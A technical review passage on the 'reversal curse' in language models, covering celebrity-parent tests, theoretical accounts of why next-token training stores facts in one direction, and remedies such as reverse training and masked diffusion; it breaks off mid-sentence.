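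The influence-function results come from models of up to 52 billion weights trained in the normal way, so the objection about fine-tuning on a few facts does not apply to them. But the scores approximate the effect of a small change to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a model could learn to generalise across word orders during training in ways that influence functions do not capture. The fine-tuning experiments do not depend on these approximations, and they lead to the same conclusion even though the two methods have different weaknesses.

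### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known example of the reversal curse comes from a test of GPT-4 on facts about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents. When they then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son.

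The two percentages cover different sets of pairs, because the reversed test included only those that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the forward direction. On those pairs, the fair comparison is 100 per cent against 33. This selection also favours the forward direction, because GPT-4 may have guessed some of the parents correctly. The scoring, however, favours the reversed direction, because GPT-4 had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer, partly to allow for parents with several children. Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 28 per cent, which may be the average over all attempts.

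GPT-4 may also have known some answers but declined to give them, since OpenAI had trained it to protect personal information. The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* reports that GPT-4, when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, cited the privacy of people who are not public figures. Berglund and colleagues therefore also tested the Llama-1 models, which had no training as assistants and so had not learned to refuse. These models were also much better at naming parents than children, so refusals cannot explain the general pattern.

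The wording of the question also matters. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues announced their paper on the Alignment Forum, they noted that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer with a different prompt. They expected it to fail more consistently on less famous actors whose surnames differ from their parents'.

The celebrity experiment is only tentative evidence, mainly because GPT-4's training data is unknown. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the data contained few sentences that mention the parent before the celebrity. But these parents also appear rarely in any order, and a model may have trouble recalling anything about a name it has seldom seen. Unlike the experiments with invented people, this one cannot separate the effect of the names' order from the effect of the parents' rarity.

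### Backward recall in humans

People also find it harder to recall things in reverse. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found similar effects with lists of digits and words. Berglund and colleagues cite evidence that the two directions may rely on different mechanisms, since changing the visual and spatial features of the material affects backward recall but not forward recall. They also cite research suggesting that other primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one order.

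People also struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, but that requires reversing 25 links, while the models failed on facts with only one. Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning a fact in one direction gives no help at all in the other.

Searching a large memory by birth date would be hard for anyone, so Allen-Zhu and Li tried to find a task that would be fairer to people. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed questions about Chinese idioms and poems, which they say many people who finished secondary school in China could answer easily. The models had great difficulty with these questions, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not report testing people on them.

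A direct comparison would also need different people for the two directions. Someone who has just answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer has both names in mind and can easily reverse them, as a language model can when the fact is in its prompt. A comment in *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* therefore suggests asking one large group for Tom Cruise's mother and another for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. That test would still be comparable only to the celebrity experiment, because we wouldn't know how often or in what order the participants had encountered the names. To match the main experiment, researchers would have to teach people invented facts in one order.

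### Tests on newer models

Newer models can usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but this is no longer much evidence about whether they can reverse facts. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, part of an online course, asks students to explain the improvement and gives the study's publication date, September 2023, as a hint. Since then, many web pages have stated the fact in the order that models used to get wrong, and newer models have probably trained on some of them. A better test is to choose little-known celebrities, check that the model can name a celebrity's parent, and then ask for that parent's child in a separate conversation.

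Newer models still fail to answer reversed questions when researchers control the training data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model with a billion weights almost never answered such questions correctly when its training data gave the facts in only one order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares training methods on four reversal benchmarks and finds that a model succeeds only if its training makes it predict the entity that the question later asks for.

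*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of real facts. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without search tools. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the article names Oasis first, "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is a direct question, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question. To separate failure to reverse a fact from not knowing it, the researchers considered only facts that a model could complete when given the preceding text of the article.

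All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions, though the gap was much smaller than in 2023. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts when asked directly and 74 per cent in reverse. Given the failures in controlled experiments, GPT-5 had probably seen many of these facts in both orders, so the result does not show that it can reverse what it learns. Its training data may give a fact in a different order from the Wikipedia article. Other pages about the Boardwalk, for example, may well mention the club before the band.

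Letting the models reason before answering almost closed the gap between direct and reverse questions. GPT-5's recall rose by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which left a difference of about 2 points. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when extra effort can bring it back. They believe reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve a stored fact, since none of the questions requires combining several facts.

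However, a model can answer a reverse question indirectly, using only the stored direction. Asked which band debuted at the Boardwalk, it can list bands from Manchester and recall where each one debuted. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that GPT-4 could use a similar method to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with the new number. A higher score with reasoning may therefore reflect a successful search rather than an ability to recall the fact in both directions.

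*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes Berglund's invented people as a strict test of reasoning models, on the grounds that a model can reach the right name only by inverting the original statement. But a model that could list the invented names might find the right one by checking each in turn. Search tools make it even easier to avoid the inversion, because a model that finds a page about Tom Cruise's family has the fact in its prompt and does not need to retrieve it from its weights.

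### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

Calderon and colleagues also turned their questions into multiple choice. In this form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers concluded that the models associate the two entities in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

But a list of options puts the missing name in the prompt. If "Oasis" is an option, the model can use the direction it has stored, from the band to the club, to check whether that name fits. Berglund's fine-tuned models could presumably have passed such a test too, although fine-tuning had not made the correct names any more probable. Choosing the right option therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

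Seo and Lim (2026, *Distilling Directional Verification*) measured the two directions separately. They had four open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, choose the child of each of 512 parents from the Wikidata database, given a list of 64 names. One method measured how probable each listed name was after the parent's name, corrected for how common the listed name was. The other measured how probable the parent's name was after each listed name. The models chose a correct child for 73 per cent of the parents with the first method and 88 per cent with the second.

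One example is the singer Paulina Rubio, the daughter of the actress Susana Dosamantes. In the parent-to-child direction, the models' top choice was the actor Diego Luna, and after the correction it was another wrong name. In the child-to-parent direction, they ranked Rubio first.

The 73 per cent in the harder direction is far above chance, whereas Berglund's models had done no better than chance. These models may have seen some of the facts in both orders. They may also have used shared surnames, since accuracy in that direction fell to 56 per cent when the list contained similar names, compared with 71 per cent in the other direction.

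In nearly all of these families the child was the famous one, as in the celebrity experiment. Seo and Lim also collected facts about famous parents with less famous children, and on these the models did better going from parent to child. That direction is therefore not harder in itself. A likely explanation is that people usually start with the famous member when they write about a family, and that the models recall the relation best in that order.

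## Why next-token training stores facts in one direction

A network that trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has to predict the film after reading the name. It never has to predict the name after reading about the film. If the name is a single token $A$ and the description a single token $B$, training on this sentence maximises

$$\log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A).$$

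The term $\log p(A \mid B)$ does not appear. In probability theory the two conditional probabilities are connected, since

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

A system that stored one joint table of names and descriptions could therefore answer in both directions. A language model has no such table and computes its predictions separately for each context, so its output after $A$ can change while its output after $B$ stays the same. Whether the output after $B$ also changes depends on how a training step alters the weights.

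### One training step in a toy model

Suppose that each entity $x$ has a fixed vector $e_x$ of length 1, and that the only trainable weights form a matrix $W$. The score of $y$ as the next token after $x$ is $e_x^\top W e_y$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One training step on "$A$, then $B$" changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \eta\, e_A (e_B - \bar p)^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar p$ is the average of all the entity vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them after $A$. The scores in the two directions then rise by

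$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(1 - \bar p \cdot e_B), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,(e_A \cdot e_B)(e_A \cdot e_B - \bar p \cdot e_A).$$

If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are orthogonal, $e_A \cdot e_B$ is zero and the step does not change the reverse score. The step affects only inputs that have a nonzero dot product with $e_A$.

Suppose that the two vectors overlap slightly, with $e_A \cdot e_B = 0.1$. With a large vocabulary, an untrained model spreads its probability over many vectors that point in different directions and almost cancel out, so $\bar p$ is close to zero. The forward score rises by about $\eta$ and the reverse score by about $0.1 \times 0.1 \times \eta$, or one hundredth as much. The ratio stays about the same as training continues, because $\bar p$ moves towards $e_B$ and reduces both gains by the same proportion.

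If training raises the forward score by 10, $B$ becomes about 22,000 times as probable relative to an answer whose score has not changed. The reverse score rises by only 0.1, making $A$ about 10 per cent more probable. Even this small gain is not specific to $A$, because the score of another name $z$ after $B$ changes by about $\eta\,(e_A \cdot e_B)(e_B \cdot e_z)$, which is just as large if $e_z$ overlaps with $e_B$ by 0.1. This fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

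An overlap of 0.1 is typical of random vectors with 100 dimensions. For random vectors with $d$ dimensions, the average reverse gain is about $1/d$ of the forward gain. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 dimensions, so the toy model would predict an even weaker reverse gain there.

### Asymmetric weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed this model over a whole course of training. Their training data gave every fact in both orders except one, which appeared in only one order. One might expect the other facts to teach the model to reverse the last one. But when the vectors are almost orthogonal, training on other pairs hardly affects the scores for this pair. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training data and the loss $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$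 on the missing direction satisfy

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}_t}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}_0} \ge \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}_0}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

with high probability at every time $t$, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the number of dimensions is large enough. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reversal loss stayed above 93 per cent of its own.

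They obtained a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed answer never exceeds that of a uniform guess. However, their simplified transformer ignores the relation when making its prediction, so it could not have learned a rule about inverse relations from any data.

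*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyses a one-layer model that takes the relation into account, representing a relation and its inverse as opposite vectors. After training in one direction only, this model gives every candidate name the same score on the reverse question. So ignoring the relation does not fully explain why Zhu's transformer fails.

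Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but for the 60 pairs, the probability of the reversed answers stayed level or fell. When they gave the model a single entity, its partner's score was high in the trained directions and close to zero in the missing ones. The theory predicts the same asymmetry for a much shallower network.

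### Facts as keys and values

Research on where transformers store facts suggests a similar explanation. Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes the activations at each position separately. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues described these blocks as key-value memories. In simplified form, a block with input $x$ computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

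If the input resembles the key $k_i$, the block adds the value $v_i$ to the activations. For example, a key might respond to Daphne Barrington, and its value might make her film more probable. An input that resembles the value does not activate the key, so the entry works in only one direction. *DiffER* (2026), which cites Geva's paper and 2022 work by Meng and colleagues, attributes the reversal curse to this one-way access.

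The update in the toy model has the same form, with $e_A$ as the key and $e_B - \bar p$ as the value. Zhu's training dynamics would therefore produce the kind of store that the key-value account describes. The account also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recognise reversed answers in multiple-choice questions, because the list of options supplies the missing key.

### Predicting the same tokens in another order

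Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a more general problem. The probability of a text can be divided into a product of conditional probabilities, or factorised, in any order. For two tokens,

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2),$$

and a text of ten tokens can be factorised in over 3.6 million orders. Next-token training uses only the order in which the text is written. A model has the factorization curse if its own predictions, multiplied together in another order, give a different probability for the same text.

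If this account is right, training on text with its tokens reversed will not be enough when names have several tokens. Reversing a sentence about Uriah Hawthorne trains the network to predict "Hawthorne" and then "Uriah", but to answer a question about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, it has to predict "Uriah" from the description and then "Hawthorne". It therefore needs text in which the order of the entities is reversed but the tokens within each entity stay in their original order.

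Kitouni and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented keys and values, each two tokens long. Ordinary next-token training gave 100 per cent accuracy from key to value and zero from value to key. Adding copies of the data with every token in reverse order changed neither figure, but swapping the key and value while keeping the tokens within each in order solved the task. A model trained to fill in hidden tokens, with the share hidden varying at random, also scored 100 per cent in both directions. A lack of backward training therefore doesn't fully explain the problem.

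The same researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on Wikipedia passages and tested it on facts from them. It reached 21 per cent accuracy on forward questions but only 5.2 per cent on backward ones, and the backward figure had barely changed since the start of fine-tuning. Its few correct backward answers therefore probably came from earlier training, when it had seen those facts in the other order.

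### Reading an entity and predicting it

The toy model keeps the entity vectors fixed, but real networks also learn their representations. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that learning them can make a large difference. They trained standard transformers on facts in which every entity was a single symbol with its own trainable vector. The networks saw some facts in both orders and others in only one, and were tested on reversing the facts they had seen in only one order. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.975.

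An extension of the toy model shows how this is possible. Let $W_r$ be the matrix for a relation such as "wife of", and suppose that examples in both orders have taught the model to use the transposed matrix $W_r^\top$ for "husband of". Then

$$e_B^\top W_r^\top e_A = e_A^\top W_r e_B,$$

so the forward and reverse scores are always equal. If the model learns a new marriage by adjusting the vectors of the two people and leaves the matrices alone, it learns both directions at once. This works only if each person has the same vector when the model reads the name and when it predicts it. With separate vectors, learning the forward fact changes the vector for reading $A$ and the one for predicting $B$. The reverse question depends on the other two.

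Wang and Sun suggest that ordinary language models have this second problem, which they call inconsistency. Such models build one representation of a name in their lower layers as they read its tokens and another in their upper layers when they predict it, and nothing forces the two to match. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, standard transformers had 0.0 per cent accuracy on reversed facts, whatever their depth.

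They then trained networks to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, following a proposal by LeCun. These networks learned reversal to a substantial degree. This supports the inconsistency account, though the new prediction task could also have helped for other reasons.

Wang and Sun propose a second cause, which they call entanglement. When two people have similar names, the names activate some of the same neurons. If those activations are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a training step that should change only the representation of the second person also changes that of the first, in proportion to $\alpha \cdot \beta$. The interference should get worse as entities share more name parts and as the network has more layers.

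The results with the modified networks agreed with both predictions. When each name part belonged to 20 entities instead of the initial 10, accuracy in deeper networks could fall almost to zero. Wider layers helped only a little. A memory layer that keeps the representations separate helped much more, with almost the same number of effective weights as the wider layers, so the problem was not a lack of capacity. But the memory layer did not help standard transformers trained to predict tokens, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle for them.

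### Does the objective prefer one reading direction?

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token prediction is not biased towards reading forwards, though the reversal curse might suggest that it is. The paper claims that reversing every text in the training data would produce an equivalent learning problem, apart from a relabelling of tokens and positions.

The formal proof is less informative than it sounds because it also reverses the mask that controls which tokens the network can see, so the network still predicts each token from the same neighbours as before. A separate argument from information theory is more useful. The total uncertainty of a text is the same from either end, so a perfect predictor would achieve the same loss in both directions. A real network might still learn one direction better than the other, and the paper reports no experiments.

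The next-token objective favours neither direction in general, but the reversal curse can still occur because each training sentence provides practice in only one. If all texts ran backwards, a model would learn to predict Daphne Barrington from her film but would fail to predict the film from her name.

A later synthetic experiment by the same author partly supports this view. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) trained networks on 40,000 pairs of random strings to predict either string from the other, using the same prompt format in both directions. When each string had one partner, a GPT-2 network with random starting weights learned both directions equally well. When five first strings shared each second string, the loss for predicting a first string was 1.16 nats higher, or a factor of about 3.2 in probability, even after subtracting the unavoidable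 uncertainty about which of the five was correct. For a simpler network without attention, the gap was 0.22 nats.

Sahasrabudhe attributes the larger gap to the transformer's design. But the networks had to produce 40,000 different strings in the harder direction and only 8,000 in the easier one, which may explain part of the gap. In a GPT-2 network already trained on ordinary text, the gap was only 0.06 nats. The experiment also trained networks on the direction it tested, so it shows how hard each direction is to learn, not whether a network trained on one direction also learns the other.

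### Where the accounts make different predictions

Most of these accounts are compatible. Kitouni and colleagues describe what the objective leaves out, Zhu and colleagues describe how training changes the weights, and the key-value account describes how the trained model stores facts. Wang and Sun go further, claiming that a standard transformer can learn to reverse new facts if it represents entities consistently. If they are right, the absence of $p(A \mid B)$ from the objective explains why training does not guarantee reversal, but does not fully explain why models fail to generalise from the many reversible facts in their training data.

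Other experiments do not easily fit this claim. Zhu's 24-layer transformer also read each entity as a single token and saw most pairs in both orders, but it failed. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model from random weights on 39,800 short sequences about 1,000 entities, with most facts in both orders, and it also scored close to zero. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities for the two-way examples and trained for three million steps, so more data or longer training may explain the different results. They also reported each network's best test result during training, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. A direct test would use one dataset and separately vary the number of two-way facts, the length of training and the number of tokens per name.

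The accounts also differ on how a model that can answer in both directions stores a fact. The key-value account implies two separate entries, whereas with consistent representations a single stored fact could answer both questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models trained to fill in hidden tokens, which can often answer reverse questions. When training never hid the entity that the reverse question asked for, accuracy fell to zero, from as much as 100 per cent on one dataset. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. In one type of model, a linear probe could not distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts.

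The researchers interpret this as evidence for two entries, but they measured the activations used to produce the answer. Those activations should differ even if both answers came from a single stored fact, because the answer to one question is the film and the answer to the other is the director. Coda-Forno and colleagues also accept that a nonlinear connection could exist.

Editing a model's weights offers another test. Wang and Sun cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which edits to a fact did not update the model's knowledge in the reverse direction. This is consistent with the model storing facts in one direction, but an editing method designed to change one answer may also leave a second, connected representation unchanged. A more informative test would start with a model that knows a fact in both directions, remove the fact in one direction, and check whether the model still knows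 it in the other.

Failure to learn the relations is an unlikely cause of the reversal errors, since the models in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* were almost equally accurate in both directions when their training included both orders.

### Stored facts and computed situations

These theories concern what a training step stores in the weights. A fact in the prompt is already in the activations, so a model can use it without retrieving it from weights that store facts in one direction. For example, attention can find an earlier mention of the film and pass on the name beside it.

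Next-token training also rewards this kind of reversal. Suppose a document states that Daphne Barrington directed a film and later says that the film's director was Daphne Barrington. At the second mention, the network has to predict her name ($A$) from the description ($B$) and the earlier sentence. Many documents repeat facts in this way, so the network can learn a general method for finding the name that also works for people it has never encountered. Zhu and colleagues found no reversal curse when the fact was in the prompt.

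A model that stores facts in one direction can still represent a chess position, because it computes the position from the moves in its prompt. The rules are stored in its weights, but it uses them in the same direction as in training, reading moves and predicting the next one.

Zhu and colleagues derived a related limit on combining facts stored in the weights. A one-layer transformer that learns "$A$ leads to $B$" and "$B$ leads to $C$" from separate sentences does not learn to answer $C$ when asked directly where $A$ leads. It can reach $C$ if it first writes $B$, because $B$ is then in its context.

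Next-token training can also fail to teach models how to use information in the prompt, but for a different reason. Kitouni and colleagues gave models a list of connections that formed several paths from one starting point, and asked for the path to a given end point. After next-token training, the models chose the right path only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. During training, the models always saw the correct earlier steps, so they could predict every step after the first by following the connections. Only the first step required looking ahead to the end point, and the models never learned to do that.

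## Training changes that restore reversal

Next-token training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" does not train a model to produce the name from the film. Researchers have found several ways to add this training, and some raise accuracy on reversed questions from zero to nearly 100 per cent. These methods could work in two ways. The model might learn that facts of this kind are reversible, so that training on a fact in one direction lets it answer questions in both. Or it might store the link from the film to the name as a second fact because the new training included it. Only the first would be the generalisation that Berglund and colleagues were looking for.

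High accuracy is compatible with both. It is more informative to ask what training the model needed before it could reverse each fact, and whether it can use the reversed fact in forms it was not trained on.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. The models still predict the next token, and the backward text works much like a second language. The researchers compared several ways of reversing a text. Reversing it word by word turns the name of Tom Cruise's mother into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another method reverses the sentence but keeps each name intact. A third cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses only the order of the segments.

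They first tested these methods on invented pairs of names. The training data contained every fact forwards and half of the facts backwards, and the networks had to reverse the other half. The table shows how often the networks succeeded.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With text reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
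| With names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With segments of up to two words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| With segments of up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Standard training failed completely, even though half the facts showed the network that the relation was reversible. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that standard transformers cannot reverse facts about entities with two-token names. Word-by-word reversal worked much worse as names got longer, because it teaches the network to produce names backwards, the problem Kitouni and colleagues had identified.

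The method's results on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies suggest that the models learned the reversed version as a second fact. After training on reversed text that kept names intact, a model could name 99.0 per cent of people from all six of their attributes and 87.8 per cent from three, but none from their birth date alone. A reversed biography ends with the person's name, so the model was trained to predict the name from the whole list of attributes. Even if some people shared a birth date, that could not explain an accuracy of zero.

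The form of the answer mattered just as much, even though a person who knew whose biography it was could give either the full name or the last name. The same model was right only 0.3 per cent of the time when asked for the last name alone. A model trained on text reversed word by word got 99.3 per cent of last names right but no full names.

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights on invented people like Berglund's. When the training text put the name first and the model had to supply the name from the description, accuracy rose from 0 to 89.7 per cent with names kept intact and to 99.0 per cent with random segments. When the training text put the description first and the model had to supply the description, accuracy rose from 4.0 to only 6.0 per cent with names kept intact, but to 70.0 per cent with random segments. Keeping names intact helps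 little with descriptions because the method still reverses the words within them.

Reverse training also helped somewhat with facts about real people. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and tested whether they could name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, a standard model succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time, and the best reverse-trained model 10.4 per cent. Both were about equally bad at naming the parents of celebrities. Reverse training did little harm to general ability. A model reverse-trained on random segments averaged 48.8 per cent on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for a standard model trained on twice as much distinct text and 47.5 for one trained on the same text only forwards.

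### Predicting hidden words from both sides

Other remedies change the prediction task but keep the text in its normal order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace the failure partly to the training objective. The largest models trained with a different objective are masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

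Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one of these, LLaDA, from scratch. It has eight billion weights and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. If $H$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in H} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{all visible tokens}).$$

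Averaged over many random choices, this loss is an upper limit on the negative log-probability that the model gives the whole text, so reducing it makes the model better at predicting whole texts. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token hidden and predicts all of them at once. It then hides some of its predictions again, for example the least confident ones, and predicts those tokens again, repeating these steps until no tokens are hidden.

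Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. It supplied the next line 48.8 per cent of the time and the preceding line 42.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 34.3 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9 and 38.0. LLaDA's gap between directions is much smaller, mainly because it scored lower on next lines. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on preceding lines is only 4.4 points, which could be chance with 496 questions. The researchers also did not control how often the lines appeared in each model's training data, or in what order.

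A later study, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, provides much better evidence. It reports results for several models fine-tuned on facts in only one order and tested in both. The table gives accuracy in the trained order, then in reverse.

| Facts | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7% / 48.3% | 62.0% / 50.0% | 89.9% / 0.5% |
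| Child to parent | 87.7% / 43.7% | 83.0% / 54.0% | 89.0% / 1.4% |
| T-REx (entities, relations and descriptions) | 92.3% / 81.5% | 83.0% / 35.0% | 89.8% / 2.3% |

Two other next-token models, Llama 3.1 8B and the more recent Qwen3.5 4B, scored between 0 and 15.9 per cent in reverse. Dream's developers made it by converting a Qwen2.5 model into a masked diffusion model, yet Dream could reverse half of the parent-to-child facts and Qwen2.5 almost none. All five models are transformers, so the reversal curse is not a limit of transformers in general.

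An earlier study by some of LLaDA's developers suggested that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token training to predict text equally well, but Nie and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of model can be compared directly on this measure. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) says that LLaDA remained behind strong next-token models such as Qwen2.5, and presents a successor of the same size that performs considerably better.

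### How masked training carries over to another word order

Masked training helps models answer reversed questions. It hides the first name in "Alice's child is Bob", so the model must predict Alice from Bob. Bob comes after the gap in that sentence but before it in the reversed question, "Bob's parent is". The *Theoretical Analysis* points out that practice with one arrangement need not help with the other, and shows how it can help in a network with a single attention layer.

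In this network, the presence of Bob ($B$) at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of Alice ($A$) at the hidden position $i$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly Bob counts as evidence for Alice, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that the hidden position pays to position $j$. Most current models use word positions only to calculate attention, so $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever Bob appears. Training with Alice hidden increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the reversed question can use the increase as long as the gap still pays attention to Bob. Next-token training on the same sentence increases $Y_{B,A}$, which is useless for predicting Alice.

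The researchers trained one-layer networks on pairs of letters in which the lowercase letter always came first, then tested them in the reverse order by giving the uppercase letter and asking for the lowercase one. Networks trained to predict masked tokens were right between 34 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on sequence length, while those trained to predict the next token were never right. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the network represented positions. With sequences of ten symbols, accuracy was 11.5 per cent when the network mixed position into the content of each token, 43.1 per cent with RoPE, the method most language models use, and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which only adds a fixed bias to attention. The training objective was the same in all three cases, so the objective alone does not determine how well a network reverses facts.

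In this theory, the model can use a fact in either word order but in only one direction of inference. The two directions depend on separate numbers, $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training teaches the one-layer network both numbers, and therefore two facts, because it sometimes hides Alice and sometimes hides Bob. The theory does not explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

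### Which name the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested directly whether a model needs practice in predicting the name that the reversed question asks for, which they call the source because the forward sentence starts with it. They compared masked language modelling, BERT's training task, in which about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text are hidden, with masked fine-tuning, a remedy they took from a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues, *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*.

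Masked fine-tuning works with ordinary next-token models. Each training example contains a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and only the complete sentence counts towards the loss. If the first copy hides Daphne Barrington's name but shows her film, the model must predict her name with the film already in its context. This trains the model in the reverse direction while it still predicts tokens from left to right. At test time, the model receives an ordinary question without the incomplete copy.

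| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between invented creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on all of these. For the celebrities and the creatures, the first two columns do not show which remedy is better, because Coda-Forno and colleagues tested one remedy on BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the other on Gemma 3, with four billion. The main result is in the last column. When training never hid the source, the models answered no reversed questions correctly, although they still saw both names together and had to predict the other one.

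A related experiment found the same problem in the forward direction. The researchers trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. The model used B to predict A, but when given "A >" and asked for the missing symbol, it was never right. A model can evidently use a name as a clue many times without learning to produce it.

These results indicate that models need training in the reverse direction, but they do not mean that the models memorize each reversed question. In the test with symbols, training hid A in "A > B", while the question was "B <", which uses a different sign for the inverse relation. The models must have learned that the two signs are inverses from other facts, which they had seen in both orders.

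Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the models had learned only that A and B go together. They gave the models "B >", where A would be the wrong answer, and the models never answered A. This is weak evidence against the simpler explanation, because every symbol has a correct partner for every relation and the models had probably learned the one for B. The invented creatures are a better test. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The researchers accept that one could call this generalisation, whether or not the model stores the two directions separately.

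Reversal also depended on which parts of the sentence were hidden during training. With masked fine-tuning on the symbols, some reversal appeared whenever the source was sometimes hidden. With masked language modelling, only hiding both the source and the target worked reliably. If the two directions had nothing in common inside the model, practice in predicting the target should not help it predict the source. The result is weak evidence that the two directions share something, though the extra practice may just have made the model better at filling gaps.

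### Looking for a "reverse" operation inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded from the models' activations that both remedies store two entries per fact. The distance between the activations for a fact and its reverse is weak evidence for this, since the two answers differ. Their linear probe tested whether the models reverse facts by a fixed step. Earlier research on word representations had found a similar pattern, in which the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model reversed facts this way, the difference between the two activations should be similar for every fact, and a probe could learn to recognise it.

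The probe found no such step. After masked fine-tuning, reversals looked like steps between unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, they looked mainly like steps between facts that shared a source, which suggests that BERT organises these facts by entity.

The researchers caution that a systematic nonlinear mapping from a fact to its reverse remains possible, and so do some linear ones. Suppose that the activations for a fact consisted of two halves, $(u, v)$, and that reversing the fact swapped them. The difference would be

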